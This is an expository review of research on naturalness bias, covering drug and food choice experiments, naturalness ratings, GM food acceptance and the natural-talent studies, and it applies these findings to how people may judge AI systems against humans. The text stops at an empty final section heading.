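# Naturalness bias in public judgments about the risks and benefits of AI

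## What naturalness bias is and how it can be tested

Naturalness bias is a preference for options seen as natural, beyond what their outcomes justify. Psychologists study it mostly through hypothetical choices. In *Do Physicians Prefer Natural Drugs?*, for example, participants imagined having a medical condition and choosing between two drugs, one with ingredients that occur in nature and one with ingredients that do not. Participants were told that researchers had studied each drug for 20 years, and that each worked in 85% of users, rarely caused mild side effects and caused serious ones in 0.5% of users. Most people given this choice take the natural drug, although these figures favour neither.

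The preference extends well beyond medicine. Meier, Dillard and Lappas (2026), in *The naturalness bias*, list vaccines, food, cigarettes, lighting and human talent among the things people like better when they are described as "natural". The preference may also affect opinions of artificial intelligence. Many people would rather have a human doctor, judge or artist than an AI system in the same role, and a liking for the natural is one of several possible reasons.

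Ji, Lappas and colleagues (2023) define the bias more narrowly in *The Naturalness Bias Influences Drug and Vaccine Decisions across Cultures*, as a tendency to prefer natural things even when they are chemically identical to synthetic ones. Dibonaventura and Chapman (2008), in *Do decision biases predict bad decisions?*, measured this preference by asking people to choose between two identical medicines, one extracted from a herb and the other synthesized in a laboratory. The wider definition also covers people who take a natural drug that works less well, and it can apply to things that aren't made of chemicals, such as a court ruling.

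### Why people prefer the natural

Rozin (2006), in *Naturalness judgments by lay Americans*, separates two kinds of reason for preferring natural things. A preference is instrumental if the person thinks the natural thing has a specific advantage, such as being healthier, more appealing or better for the environment. It is ideational if the person thinks natural things are morally or aesthetically better in themselves, regardless of their effects.

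Cancer patients and carers interviewed for *Anything that helps* favoured naturally occurring psychedelics over synthetic ones because the natural ones seemed "less risky". Participants also wanted products that had gone through rigorous scientific testing. Preferring natural products on these grounds is instrumental because it depends on beliefs about safety, and good enough evidence that the synthetic version is safe ought to overturn it.

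An ideational preference does not depend on evidence about safety in this way. According to Rozin, Americans usually justify their preference for natural things in instrumental terms. But the preference usually stays largely intact when an experimenter removes those reasons, for instance by saying that the natural and artificial versions are chemically identical. When Rozin's team challenged people on this point, many said that natural is "just better". The same person can hold both kinds of preference, and each may strengthen the other.

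The word "bias" fits the two kinds differently. Someone who thinks a plant extract must be gentler than a synthetic drug, despite seeing equal figures for side effects, has probably made a mistake, but someone who simply cares where a drug comes from has made no mistake about the drug. Dibonaventura and Chapman treat decision biases as departures from utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, but utility theory allows people to value naturalness. "Bias" here means only that the outcomes do not account for the preference, whether or not the person is wrong to have it.

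Both kinds of preference also differ from a sensible guess that things in long use are safer than new ones. Long use gives harms time to come to light, so the guess is reasonable when there is little else to go on. It tracks age, though, and not origin: it would favour an old synthetic drug over an extract from a newly discovered plant. In the two-drug scenario it favours neither, since both drugs have the same 20 years of study behind them. (A participant might still reason that people have lived alongside the natural ingredients for much longer than that, which is one reason to ask participants what they believe.)

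Scott and Rozin, in *Actually, natural is neutral*, accept that human interventions can have unforeseen effects, but argue that the same fear applies to anything new and could have blocked antibiotics and water filtration. Natural origin also gives little protection. Herbal weight-loss remedies containing ephedra, an Asian shrub, were linked to dozens of deaths in the United States before a ban in 2003.

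### The preference as a sum

A simple sum keeps these reasons apart. Suppose that a person values each option as follows:

value of an option = expected value of its outcomes + *w* × *n*

Here *n* is 1 for the natural option and 0 for the other, and *w* is the weight that the person gives to naturalness as such. To get the expected value of the outcomes, take each possible outcome, multiply its value by the probability that the person assigns to it, and add up the results. Instrumental reasons enter through the outcomes and ideational reasons through *w*. Write *E* for the expected value of an option's outcomes. The person then picks the natural option when

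(*E* of the natural option − *E* of the other option) + *w* > 0.

An everyday choice shows only that the whole left-hand side is positive. A woman who drinks herbal tea instead of taking a sleeping pill may do so because she expects fewer side effects from the tea, giving naturalness no weight, or because she dislikes the pill for being synthetic, even though she thinks it is better.

Choices reveal *w* in two situations. When the outcomes are equal, the bracket is zero and only *w* remains, so a steady preference for the natural option means that *w* is positive. When a person chooses the natural option despite its worse outcomes, *w* must outweigh the loss. For example, if the natural drug worked in 80% of users and the synthetic one in 85%, with everything else the same, naturalness would have to be worth at least five percentage points of effectiveness to anyone who chose the natural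 drug.

When the outcomes are equal, even a slight preference for the natural option can decide the choice, so the choice shows the direction of the preference but almost nothing about its strength. If people accept a worse outcome to get the natural option, their preference must be at least strong enough to outweigh that loss. Meier and Lappas (2016), in *The Influence of Safety, Efficacy, and Medical Condition Severity*, tested both situations. About 79% of participants chose the natural drug when outcomes were equal, but only about 20% still chose it when it was less safe or less effective.

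*Consumers Prefer “Natural” More for Preventatives Than for Curatives* (Scott, Rozin and Small, 2020) showed that the outcome part of the sum can have a large effect even without *w*. It started from the premise that consumers believe natural products are safer but less potent. Let *s* be the importance of safety to a person and *p* the importance of potency. If the person thinks the natural product is one unit safer and one unit weaker, its advantage in outcomes is *s* − *p*. People who want to prevent an illness care more about safety and less about potency than people who want to cure one, so *s* − *p* should be larger for prevention.

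In an online experiment with 1,004 Americans, participants did prefer the natural product more strongly for prevention than for cure in all nine scenarios, which ranged from vitamin deficiency to house mould. The sum also predicts that this pattern should reverse if the natural product is the riskier and more potent one, because its advantage becomes *p* − *s*. Participants given that description did prefer the natural product more for curing than for preventing.

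None of this measures *w*. If a person gives naturalness the same weight in preventing and curing, subtracting one preference from the other cancels *w*. Scott and colleagues explain why the preference for natural products varies, but leave open how much of it would remain if beliefs about safety and potency played no part.

### Four conditions for a matched-outcome test

A matched-outcome test is an experiment that gives two options the same stated results and varies only whether each is natural, or human or machine-made. It is the direct way to look for *w*. Questionnaires are an alternative, and Bayerman, Li and colleagues, in *Development of a Naturalness Preference Scale*, built one to measure how people differ in their liking for the natural. But a person may agree that natural foods are better because of what they believe about health, so a high score need not reveal anything about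 *w*. A good matched-outcome test meets four conditions:

1. The experimenter states that the outcomes are equal.
2. Participants believe it.
3. Participants may answer "no preference".
4. The options do not differ in other ways that matter to people, such as who would be to blame for a bad result or how familiar each option is.

Many studies of natural products do not hold outcomes equal, sometimes for good reason. Scott and colleagues told participants that natural and synthetic vitamin B12 cost the same but did not say how safe or potent each was, because they wanted to see what people would infer. Participants might therefore have preferred the natural vitamin for entirely instrumental reasons, such as expecting it to be safer or more potent.

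To match outcomes, experimenters can give equal figures for two products or stipulate that the products are chemically identical. Products with equal figures could still differ in ways that nobody listed, such as a drug's interactions with other medicines. Stipulating chemical identity rules out such differences, but it suits only some comparisons, because a drug whose ingredients do not occur in nature cannot be the same substance as one whose ingredients do. Outside chemistry, the closest equivalent is to show people the same text or picture under two different labels.

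Getting participants to believe that the two drugs are equally safe is harder. In *Do Physicians Prefer Natural Drugs?*, non-physicians rated the natural drug 0.76 points safer on a nine-point scale just after reading identical safety figures for both drugs. Rozin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Americans believe in the benevolence of nature*, cite evidence from Li and Chapman (2012) that most Americans do not believe claims that two options are identical. This is a serious problem for the ideational reading, because if participants still think the natural drug is safer, the bracket in the sum is not zero, and an instrumental preference will look like an ideational one.

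The physicians' responses are more informative here because, on average, they rated the two drugs as equally safe and effective, yet 79% still chose the natural one. This evidence is not conclusive, since participants rated the drugs after choosing, and some may have adjusted their ratings to fit their choice or what they thought a doctor should say.

A survey that does not let people say they have no preference can make naturalness bias look stronger than it is. In 1998, Baron and colleagues asked obstetricians and gynaecologists about two hormone therapies described as identical. About 31% preferred the natural one, 3% preferred the human-made one and 66% had no preference. If the survey had forced a choice and the indifferent doctors had split evenly, 64% of the total would have picked the natural therapy. If all of them had used naturalness to break the tie, 97% would have picked it.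 Either figure would look like a strong bias, even though two thirds of the group had no preference.

The answers of the physicians who were asked about the two drugs are consistent with this. A separate group, who answered on a nine-point scale where 5 meant "no preference", averaged only 5.41. In a survey of the public, Verasight's *Natural or synthetic* (2026), a quarter of 1,000 American adults had no preference between a natural and a synthetic drug.

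Other differences between the options can be just as misleading. *Would you rather be injured by lightning or a downed power line* compares a natural hazard with a human-made one, and people tend to prefer the lightning even when the injury is the same. But unlike lightning, a power line has an owner who may have neglected it, so some of the preference may reflect anger at the owner rather than naturalness bias.

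Familiarity alone can have very large effects. *Status quo bias drives public support for drug policy in the USA* compared support for legalizing real drugs with predicted support for hypothetical drugs that had the same attributes. For aspirin, tobacco and alcohol, which are all legal and well known, support was 24 to 62 percentage points higher for the real drug. If an experiment compares a familiar natural product with an unfamiliar artificial one, researchers could mistake a familiarity effect of that size for an effect of naturalness. Differences in taste, smell and appearance can also interfere. *Challenging the Biomimetic Promise* notes that much of the research concerns products that people put in or on their bodies, or products and environments whose natural and artificial versions also differ in their sensory qualities.

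A test can meet all four conditions and still exaggerate how much naturalness matters in daily life. When people compare two drugs with identical figures side by side, they tend to focus on the one thing that differs. Ji and colleagues found that about 90% of American participants and 86% of Chinese participants chose the natural drug from such a pair. When each person saw only one drug and rated how likely they were to take it on a nine-point scale, Americans gave the natural drug an average of 7.45 and the synthetic one 6.67. The Chinese averages were 6.57 and 6.41, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

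### The question about AI

Zhang and Yu (2023), in *The Concept, Manifestations, and Causes of Naturalness Preference*, name the acceptance of emerging technologies as a subject for future research on this bias. The bias is difficult to test for with AI because people often prefer the human option, but that preference alone does not show that naturalness is the reason.

Suppose that a hospital offers a patient two readings of a scan, one by a radiologist and one by an AI system, and that each misses five tumours in every hundred. The stated outcomes match. The patient picks the radiologist, and may do so for any of several reasons that have nothing to do with nature:

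- Accountability: the patient may want a person who can answer for a mistake and suffer some penalty for it.
- Effort: people may value the work that a human puts into a task and feel that a machine has put in none.
- Fear of error: the patient may doubt the stated figure, or expect the AI system to fail in strange ways that nobody would catch.
- Lack of a mind: people may think that AI cannot understand what it is doing, a belief related to the stereotypes about machine thought studied in *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025).
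- Economic interest: radiologists, illustrators and others may oppose AI because it threatens their income.

An experimenter can test some of these rival explanations by changing one circumstance and keeping the AI system the same. For example, the experimenter could tell patients that the hospital takes the same responsibility for the system's mistakes as for a radiologist's. If patients then stop preferring the radiologist, accountability explains the preference better than naturalness does, because the system is just as artificial as before. If they still prefer the radiologist, naturalness is only one of the remaining explanations.

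Positive evidence would have to link the preference to naturalness itself. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) offers some, since perceived unnaturalness helped predict which uses of AI people accept, even after accounting for their views of the risks and benefits. But people may call a use of AI unnatural because they already object to it. It is also not obvious that a radiologist's reading counts as natural, since laypeople tend to call a thing natural when humans have not interfered with it.

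## What people count as natural, and where AI fits

*The Nature Of Natural* (Scott, 2017) reports that consumers call a thing natural when it has had little human intervention or processing and contains no additives. This definition does not fit easily with debates about AI, in which people treat the human option as the natural one.

### How people rate naturalness

Researchers often ask people to rate naturalness from 0 (completely unnatural) to 100 (completely natural). In *Are additives unnatural?*, Scott and Rozin (2017) taught participants the scale by having them rate a tree on an unclimbed peak in the Andes, which should score near 100; a plastic toy pistol, near 0; and a hard-boiled egg, somewhere in between. The American students in their first experiment rated organic milk about 91 on average and conventional milk about 48.

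These ratings depend heavily on what people have done to a thing, even when its contents end up the same. Rozin asked adults waiting at Philadelphia's main train station to rate spring water containing 0.1% minerals, and they gave it 96.4. The rating fell to 69.6 if a processing plant had removed the minerals, and to 67.5 if the plant had then put the same minerals back. The restored water scored 29 points lower than the original despite having the same composition. Adding sugar to tomato paste and then removing it lowered its rating by about 20 points.

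The restored products scored 2 to 7 points lower than products that had gone through only the first step, although the composition of those products had changed. The smallest of these gaps could easily be due to chance. People were much more willing to accept the restored products than the naturalness ratings might suggest. On a separate 100-point scale, acceptability fell by 5 to 8 points for the water and about 15 for the tomato paste.

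The type of process also affects how natural something seems. In *The Meaning of “Natural”* (2005), chemical changes reduced perceived naturalness much more than physical changes did. Rozin also reports that people judged a cocker spaniel only modestly less natural than a wolf, but a plant or animal with a single inserted gene far less natural than the original, even though selective breeding changes an animal's genome much more than inserting one gene does. It hardly mattered whether the gene came from the same species or from a different kingdom of life, although Zhang and Yu cite other evidence that genes from distant species reduce perceived naturalness more.

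Adding something usually reduces perceived naturalness more than removing the same thing, a pattern Scott and Rozin call additivity dominance. They asked students about dogs and corn plants in which scientists had added or removed a gene, which only made the colour lighter. Removing a gene lowered naturalness ratings by 44.6 points, and adding one lowered them by 47.6. For milk and orange juice, the drops were 28.8 points for removing an ingredient and 32.8 for adding it. The difference between adding and removing is reliable but small compared with the effect of making either change.

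### Contagion and extra processing

One might suspect that people simply dislike the word "additive". But participants rated "orange juice with a pulp additive" no less natural than "pulp-fortified orange juice", even though they had much worse associations with "additive" than with "fortified". Scott and Rozin consider two other explanations:

- Extra processing: adding an ingredient takes more human work than removing one, because somebody must first obtain the ingredient, often by extracting it from something else.
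- Contagion: people think that contact passes on an invisible essence, so that a foreign substance contaminates whatever it touches. Beliefs of this kind are usually insensitive to dose, which means that a trace does almost as much harm as a large amount.

To test these explanations, Scott and Rozin gave 194 Americans day-by-day accounts of how producers had made bottles of milk and juice. Some producers added 5% more of an ingredient, such as fat or vitamin C. Others added three times as much, all at once or in three rounds.

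| What the producer did | Average naturalness |
|---|---|
| Added nothing | 83.0 |
| Added 5% in one round | 62.0 |
| Added 15% in one round | 58.3 |
| Added 15% in three rounds | 53.6 |

The first small addition lowered the naturalness rating by 21 points. Tripling the dose lowered it by only 3.7 more, as both explanations predict. Splitting the tripled dose over three rounds lowered it by another 4.7 points, which favours extra processing, because only the amount of processing had changed. But the three rounds lowered the rating by 29 points in total, far less than the 63 expected if each round had as much effect as the first. Scott and Rozin therefore suspect that both explanations are partly right and that contagion matters more. They do not know why the first intervention has such a large effect.

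Contagion could also explain the ratings of the restored water. If people think the processing plant left a trace in the water, putting the minerals back will not remove it.

### How a human can count as natural

The food scale does not transfer directly to AI. A plastic toy scores lowest, near zero, because people made it. People also make novels, court rulings and medical diagnoses, so by this standard a novel would be artificial whether a person or an AI system wrote it.

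Zhang and Yu propose a continuum of perceived naturalness that runs from natural objects to handmade goods to machine-made goods. They suggest that handmade goods seem natural because people have made things by hand for thousands of years, and because people think a maker's touch passes warmth and other good qualities into the object. Human contact may therefore make an apple seem less natural, but make a bowl seem more natural than a factory-made one.

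These judgments are consistent if people judge how far each thing is from nature. A human doctor would then count as natural only in comparison with an AI system. But the continuum summarizes separate studies, and people may like handmade goods for other reasons, such as the effort that went into them.

A technology that imitates nature may not get the approval that people give to natural things. *Challenging the Biomimetic Promise* showed 238 people in Germany three university buildings and told half of them that nature had inspired the designs, such as a pavilion whose fibres imitated the wood of certain cacti. This information made no significant difference to how acceptable or sustainable people found the buildings. By analogy, telling people that the brain inspired an AI system's design might do little to make the system more acceptable to them.

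### Natural talent

People also use "natural" to mean inborn, as when they call someone a natural musician. Zhang and Yu include this meaning in a three-domain model of the preference for naturalness, which covers environments, objects and human abilities. In this model, people prefer wild places to built ones, objects that occur naturally or are handmade, and inborn talent over skill gained through effort.

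In *Naturals and Strivers*, Tsay and Banaji (2011) told professional musicians about two pianists with equal achievements. One, the "natural", had shown early signs of innate ability, and the other, the "striver", early signs of motivation and perseverance. The musicians judged the natural to be more talented and more hirable. In a second experiment, experts again favoured the natural but non-experts did not. According to Scientific American's *Why Whiz Kids Win*, the clips participants heard came from the same recording, so the playing could not explain the difference.

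Tsay later found a similar preference in business, although people there tend to say that hard work matters more than talent. Behavioral Scientist's *People Favor Naturals Over Strivers* reports that 58% of participants preferred an entrepreneur described as a natural. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Prefer Hiring “Naturals” Over Hardworking “Strivers”* reports that, to back a natural, experts would accept an entrepreneur with 28 fewer IQ points, four and a half fewer years of leadership experience or about $39,000 less capital already raised.

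This preference may be partly practical. If two pianists have achieved the same so far, an employer could reasonably think that the more talented one has more room to improve. That reasoning explains hiring decisions better than it explains different ratings for the same recording.

The talent studies are only indirect evidence about AI because they compare one person with another. An AI system has no inborn talent in the ordinary sense, since its abilities come from engineering and training. But radiologists also learn their skill through years of training. If people value inborn ability, that preference should favour humans over AI mainly in work they associate with a gift, such as composing music.

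Zhang and Yu add that people generally consider effort more natural the less it relies on outside help. Athletes who improve by taking steroids seem less natural than those who only train, and cosmetic surgery seems less natural than diet and exercise. A student who uses AI to write an essay might therefore attract the same kind of disapproval, even though the student is still nominally the author.

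### When people think a thing ought to be natural

People object to only some artificial things, and few would object to a toaster for being unnatural. In *Essentialism, Moral Opposition, and the Aversion to Genetically Modified Foods*, Hingston (2018) argues that people object to human intervention in things they believe should be natural. If so, people should find a genetically modified food more acceptable when it is openly presented as man-made.

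In the first experiment, 351 people saw an advertisement for a fruit carrying the Nike brand. The fruit appeared either in a box, like a manufactured product, or growing on a tree. Some advertisements also gave its purpose, which was to reduce athletes' reliance on sports drinks. When the advertisement called the fruit genetically modified, the averages were as follows:

| How the advertisement presented the fruit | Intention to buy (1–7) | Naturalness (0–100) |
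|---|---|---|
| In a box, with a purpose | 4.54 | 58 |
| In a box, no purpose | 3.72 | 61 |
| On a tree, with a purpose | 3.93 | 63 |
| On a tree, no purpose | 3.25 | 64 |

People were most willing to buy the version with the lowest naturalness rating. When the advertisement called the fruit "all natural", the box instead made people less willing to buy it.

Hingston then tried other ways of making food look man-made. Visitors to a farmers' market were more willing to buy a genetically modified apple if it was blue than if it was an ordinary red (4.43 against 3.80). They also objected slightly less on moral grounds to selling the blue one, although both objections were weak (1.70 against 2.22 on a nine-point scale). In a grocery shop, 45% of customers tried a modified plum if they saw its packaging before hearing that it was modified, compared with 27% if they heard about the modification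 first.

An experiment with breakfast cereal gives the clearest evidence, because the product and its advertising stayed the same while the supermarket aisle changed. When the cereal contained genetically modified oats, participants were more willing to buy it in the energy-drink aisle than among fresh produce. They also found it less morally objectionable and more useful. Its naturalness ratings did not differ significantly between the aisles. The aisle also did not significantly affect willingness to buy an "all natural" version, so participants did not simply prefer cereal next to energy drinks.

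Across the experiments, Hingston estimated the average gain from presenting modified food as man-made at 0.57, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.20 to 0.95. The results varied widely between studies, so the size of the effect in a new setting is hard to predict. The measurements also don't fully test the explanation. Participants in the pretests were asked whether each product, package or aisle seemed man-made or natural, but not whether they thought the food ought to be natural.

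Hingston doubts that contagion explains opposition to modified food, because the boxed fruit was just as "contaminated" as the fruit on the tree. Contagion could still help explain why people rate modified food as unnatural. Whether they mind this may depend on what they think the food is supposed to be.

### What this predicts about AI

In the sum from the previous section, *w* was the weight a person gives to naturalness. If Hingston is right, *w* varies with what the person is judging. It should be close to zero for things people expect to be artificial and larger for things they think ought to be natural.

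People will therefore probably object little to AI they see as a tool, such as a spam filter or a route planner, however artificial it is. They will probably object more when AI takes over a role they think belongs to people, such as comforting the dying or judging a crime. The same system could provoke different reactions in different roles. For example, people might see a program that searches old cases for a judge as office equipment, but think that one that passes sentence has taken the judge's place.

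This pattern alone would not show that naturalness is responsible, since concerns about accountability or a machine's lack of understanding could produce it too. Researchers would also need to ask people why a human should fill the role, or how unnatural a given use of AI seems to them.

Making AI more humanlike could help separate two versions of the naturalness explanation. If people dislike an AI counsellor because it seems too far from nature, a warmer voice and a human face should make it more acceptable. But if they dislike it because they think a counsellor ought to be human, the human face might make it less acceptable, just as the modified apple did worse when it looked like an ordinary one. In that case, a counsellor that is plainly a machine, with a stated purpose, might do better.

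If people think that AI contaminates human work, one AI-written paragraph should lower their opinion of an essay almost as much as ten would. Using AI to add a paragraph should also lower their opinion slightly more than using AI to delete one. Human contact might have the reverse effect, so that even a small human adjustment makes an algorithm's forecast more acceptable. These predictions extend findings about milk and juice to a very different subject, and they could easily be wrong.

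## Choosing the natural option when outcomes are equal or worse

In 2004, Paul Rozin's team published two studies, of American students and a representative sample of American adults, that tested whether people still prefer natural foods and medicines when they have no practical reason to. Many participants preferred the natural version of a product at first. When the researchers told them that the artificial version was just as healthy or, for medicines, just as effective, the great majority of those who had preferred the natural version still did. A majority of them still preferred it when told that the two versions were chemically identical.

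Cheng and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *An Aversion to Intervention*, report that people strongly preferred a natural apple to a commercially grown one, and that this preference did not change when they learned that the apples tasted the same, were equally healthy and were chemically identical. People who believed this had no reason to expect the natural apple to do them more good. But they could still have thought that growing it did less damage to soil or wildlife, which would be an instrumental reason for wanting it.

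### Hypothetical and real choices

In Meier and Lappas's experiments, 79% of participants chose the natural drug when asked a hypothetical question in which they had to pick one of two drugs. Participants in *Do Physicians Prefer Natural Drugs?* also had to pick one of two. The natural drug was chosen by 87.5% of non-physicians for themselves, and 74.3% of physicians said they would prescribe it to a patient.

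In May 2026, Verasight put much the same choice to 1,000 American adults, who could also say that they had no preference. About 36% strongly preferred the natural drug, 22% slightly preferred it, 25% had no preference, and 17% preferred the synthetic drug. Among people with a preference, 78% favoured the natural drug, very close to Meier and Lappas's figure. Verasight weighted its results to match the adult population on age, income, education and other characteristics, so the preference is not limited to the students and online volunteers who take part in many psychology experiments.

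Hypothetical answers have no consequences, so researchers have also observed what people choose when offered real products. In *A Behavioral Confirmation and Reduction of the Natural versus Synthetic Drug Bias*, Meier, Dillard and colleagues (2019) offered people a pain reliever as a thank-you gift after what seemed to be a personality study. *People overwhelmingly choose "natural" products, from chocolate to drugs* (Dolan, 2024) describes four later experiments by Meier and other colleagues.

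| What people chose between | People in the experiment | Share choosing natural |
|---|---|---|
| Pain relievers, first experiment | 109 | 86% |
| Pain relievers, second experiment | 100 | 93% |
| "Performance-enhancing" drinks | 174 | 84% |
| Blood-clotting drugs given by finger prick | 52 | 73% of volunteers |
| Chocolates that might upset the stomach | 98 | 84% of volunteers |
| Stickers to keep | 200 | 66% |

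Both drinks were water, and the finger prick was a sham, although a research assistant in a lab coat prepared for it with gloves and alcohol wipes. At most 52 people chose between the clotting drugs, so the margin of error on that result is at least 12 percentage points.

These experiments show that people act on the preference even when they think they are taking a small risk. The experiments are weaker evidence that people value naturalness for its own sake, because participants could still expect the natural product to be better. Participants offered stickers, for example, rated the ones with natural ink as more appealing and of higher quality.

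### When the natural option is worse

The fall from 79% to 20% in Meier and Lappas's experiments, when the natural drug became less safe or less effective, compares different groups of people. If the groups were otherwise alike, the figures divide people roughly as follows:

- 20% would take the natural drug even though it is worse.
- 59% would take it when the outcomes are equal, but not when it is worse.
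- 21% would take the synthetic drug even when the outcomes are equal.

Only about a quarter of the people who choose the natural drug when outcomes are equal (20% of respondents, out of 79%) would accept a worse drug to get it. For the other 59%, naturalness has some influence, but less than the difference in safety or effectiveness. Some of them may have no real preference and use the label only to break a tie.

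How strongly people say they prefer the natural option is a poor guide to what they would give up for it. In the Verasight survey, 36% strongly preferred the natural drug when choosing it meant giving up nothing, well above the 20% who accepted a worse drug in the earlier experiments. That 20% would also change depending on how much worse the drug was. More people would presumably accept a slightly higher risk of a headache than a much higher risk of a stroke.

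If people choose between human and AI work as they do between natural and synthetic options, most patients who prefer a radiologist at equal accuracy would switch to an AI system that missed clearly fewer tumours. A survey that covered only equal accuracy would then greatly overstate how firmly people resist AI.

### How much of the 20% could be inattention

Some of the people who chose the worse drug may have missed the sentence that said it was worse. Other surveys give a rough idea of how common such lapses are. In a survey of 301 Americans by Rozin and colleagues, 12% did not disagree that a plastic toy gun is natural, 3% did not disagree that they had driven to Antarctica, and fewer than 1% did not confirm that they were human. In two experiments by Scott and colleagues, 4% to 5% could not say afterwards whether they had read about preventing a problem or curing one.

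What inattentive people do also matters. If they click at random, half of them will choose the natural drug. If they notice the word "natural" but miss the figures, they should choose it about as often as people who think the drugs are equal, which is 79% of the time. Let *r* be the share of inattentive people, *q* the probability that one of them chooses the natural drug, and *x* the share of attentive people who do. Then

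0.20 = *r* × *q* + (1 − *r*) × *x*.

Solving for *x* gives the share of attentive people who would knowingly take the worse drug:

| Share of people who are inattentive | *x* if they click at random | *x* if they notice only "natural" |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18% | 17% |
| 12% | 16% | 12% |

Inattention could explain the whole 20% only if 40% of participants clicked at random, or if 25% noticed only the label. Both figures are far above the rates at which participants failed attention checks in the other surveys. Overlooking one number in a description of a drug is easier than wrongly answering a question about whether one is human, so the true rate of inattention could be higher than those checks suggest. Still, a reasonable guess is that between one in eight and one in six people would knowingly take a worse drug because it is natural.

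These people knowingly chose the less safe drug only if they believed what the researchers told them. Someone who doubted that the natural drug was less safe may not have thought they were giving anything up.

### Preventing and curing

Scott and colleagues attribute the stronger preference for natural products in prevention to a belief that these products are safer but weaker. In Rozin and colleagues' study, 42% of participants agreed that natural medicines are usually safer than artificial ones, but only 25% agreed that they are usually more effective.

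Scott and colleagues also tested their idea with real products. They asked 800 people to choose one of 50 products for preventing colds or one of 50 for treating cold symptoms. Half of the products in each set were natural, and some participants would receive the product they chose. Among people choosing a product to prevent colds, 73% picked a natural one, compared with only 55% of those choosing a product to treat symptoms.

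A 2012 national health survey shows a larger gap. Nearly 10,000 American adults had used an alternative therapy, such as acupuncture or a herbal supplement, in the past year. Of those who used their main therapy for general wellness or prevention, 65% said they had chosen it partly because it was natural, compared with 40% of the others. People who use these therapies to stay well may differ from other users in many ways, so the survey is weaker evidence of cause than the experiment.

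Further experiments varied how safe and potent the natural drug was. When it was slightly safer than the synthetic drug, people's preference for it was 0.37 points stronger for prevention than for cure on a seven-point scale. When it was much safer, the gap grew to 0.95 points. The gap widened similarly when the natural drug was much weaker rather than slightly weaker. People's ratings of how much safety and potency mattered to them accounted for about half of this gap.

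The effect may also explain why Rozin's team found a stronger preference for natural foods than for natural medicines, since people tend to eat well to stay healthy and take medicine once they are ill. Cheng and Mukhopadhyay describe a related finding by Li and Gal, that people prefer natural medicines more for psychological conditions than for physical ones because they think natural drugs are less likely to do harm when used for psychological conditions.

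In one of these experiments, Scott and colleagues told participants that the US drug regulator had rated a natural drug 10 out of 100 for potency and 90 for safety, and a synthetic drug 90 for potency and 80 for safety. When the aim was prevention, the average preference was 4.02 on a scale where 4 meant indifference. Answers varied widely, so many participants must have clearly preferred one drug or the other. Those who preferred the natural drug were willing to give up 80 points of potency, perhaps because they valued naturalness itself or because they cared a great deal about the extra ten points of safety.

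### Whether people believe that the options are equal

The main objection to these experiments rests on Li and Chapman's finding that most Americans doubt claims that two options are identical. Most of their participants also thought natural foods were tastier, safer, healthier and better for the environment. If participants in the drug experiments had similar beliefs, many may have chosen the natural drug because they expected a better result, regardless of the figures they were given.

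Other studies support this objection. Meier and Lappas found that people were more likely to choose the natural drug the safer they thought it was relative to the synthetic one. Rozin and colleagues gave participants several pairs of products that were equal in some stated respect and asked which was better, with "equal" as a possible answer. The last two columns below are approximate because they are calculated from rounded percentages.

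| Product | What was equal | Natural better | Equally good | Artificial better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin | Chemical composition | 57% | 35% | 8% |
| Laundry soap | Effectiveness in consumer tests | 38% | 46% | 16% |
| Antibiotic | Number of lives saved | 34% | 59% | 7% |
| Face mask | Protection rating | 15% | 67% | 18% |

Participants were asked which soap would clean their laundry better. More than half picked one of the two, although they had just read that tests had found no difference. Most (81%) also thought the natural soap was safer, although they had no information about safety.

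People who doubt that two products are equal sometimes favour the synthetic one. A third of participants doubted that the masks gave equal protection, and slightly more of them chose the synthetic mask than the natural one. The natural vitamin was far more popular than the natural mask, perhaps because people swallow vitamins and take them to prevent illness. The wording of the questions may also have mattered. Participants had to say which mask protected better, but only which vitamin was "better", so someone who valued a plant origin for its own sake could choose the natural vitamin while accepting that the two were chemically identical.

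Li and Chapman's objection does not change the practical finding. People who see equal figures for two drugs mostly choose the natural one, so a hospital that publishes such figures should expect its patients to do the same, whether or not they believe the figures. The objection does weaken the claim that people value naturalness for its own sake, and the remaining evidence for that claim is mixed.

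The best evidence for choosing the natural option when outcomes are equal comes from physicians who rated the two drugs as equally safe and effective, but their preference for the natural drug was weak once they could answer "no preference". When choosing for patients, they averaged 5.15 on a nine-point scale where 5 meant no preference, a difference small enough to be due to chance. One might expect physicians who thought natural drugs were simply better to want them for their patients too.

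In one of Scott and colleagues' experiments, some participants received no information about the safety or potency of two drugs. They rated the natural drug as equally potent and only very slightly less risky, but they still preferred it, by 1.27 points above the midpoint of a seven-point scale for prevention and 0.89 points for cure. Their beliefs about safety and potency seem too weak to explain this preference. However, participants rated the drugs after choosing, and some may have rated them as equal only because the description mentioned no difference.

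Another experiment asked 604 people to choose a cold remedy while prioritizing either their moral values or the best balance of risks and benefits. People preferred the natural remedy more strongly when they prioritized their moral values (5.71 against 5.29 for prevention, and 5.33 against 4.65 for cure). Safety alone would not explain this difference. But people may have thought the most ethical remedy was the one that did the least harm to the environment, in which case they were still considering outcomes.

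Using data from 41 countries as well as surveys and experiments, Cheng and Mukhopadhyay found that people who believe strongly in the Protestant work ethic (hard work, frugality and self-reliance) are more likely to prefer natural healthcare. They argue that such people dislike outside intervention in general, and prefer natural treatments because these seem to involve less of it. If so, the preference for natural options may come partly from a dislike of intervention.

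These results suggest that some people value naturalness for its own sake, but on average they give it little weight compared with safety and effectiveness.

### Reducing the bias with a short appeal

If doubts about safety drive much of the preference, arguments about safety should weaken it. Meier and colleagues tested this with a short appeal to reason, using a stronger version in an experiment with 350 people and a weaker one in another with 356. Both versions described the bias towards natural drugs and included the point that both natural and synthetic drugs can be good or bad, depending on the context. A control group read no appeal.

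Both versions of the appeal reduced the preference for the natural drug, at least partly by changing how safe and effective people thought the drugs were. The appeal therefore seems to have changed mainly people's instrumental reasons for the preference, and it may have had less effect on anyone who simply thinks that natural is better. Some participants may also have guessed which answer the researchers wanted, since they had just read that preferring natural drugs was a bias.

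Such appeals may work least well on the people with the strongest bias. In their 2026 review, Meier and colleagues suggest that these people may also be more sceptical of science, which would give them less reason to trust a researcher's reassurance.

Comparing physicians with non-physicians gives a rough idea of how much the bias might shrink with more thorough knowledge. On the nine-point scale, non-physicians averaged 1.91 points above "no preference" and physicians averaged 0.41, almost four fifths less. Training may not be the only cause, since the physicians were also nearly 20 years older on average. When both groups had to pick a drug, the difference between them was small enough to be due to chance. Medical knowledge may make people more willing to say that the choice does not matter, but most may still take the natural drug if they have to choose.

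## Naturalness and the judgment of risk and benefit

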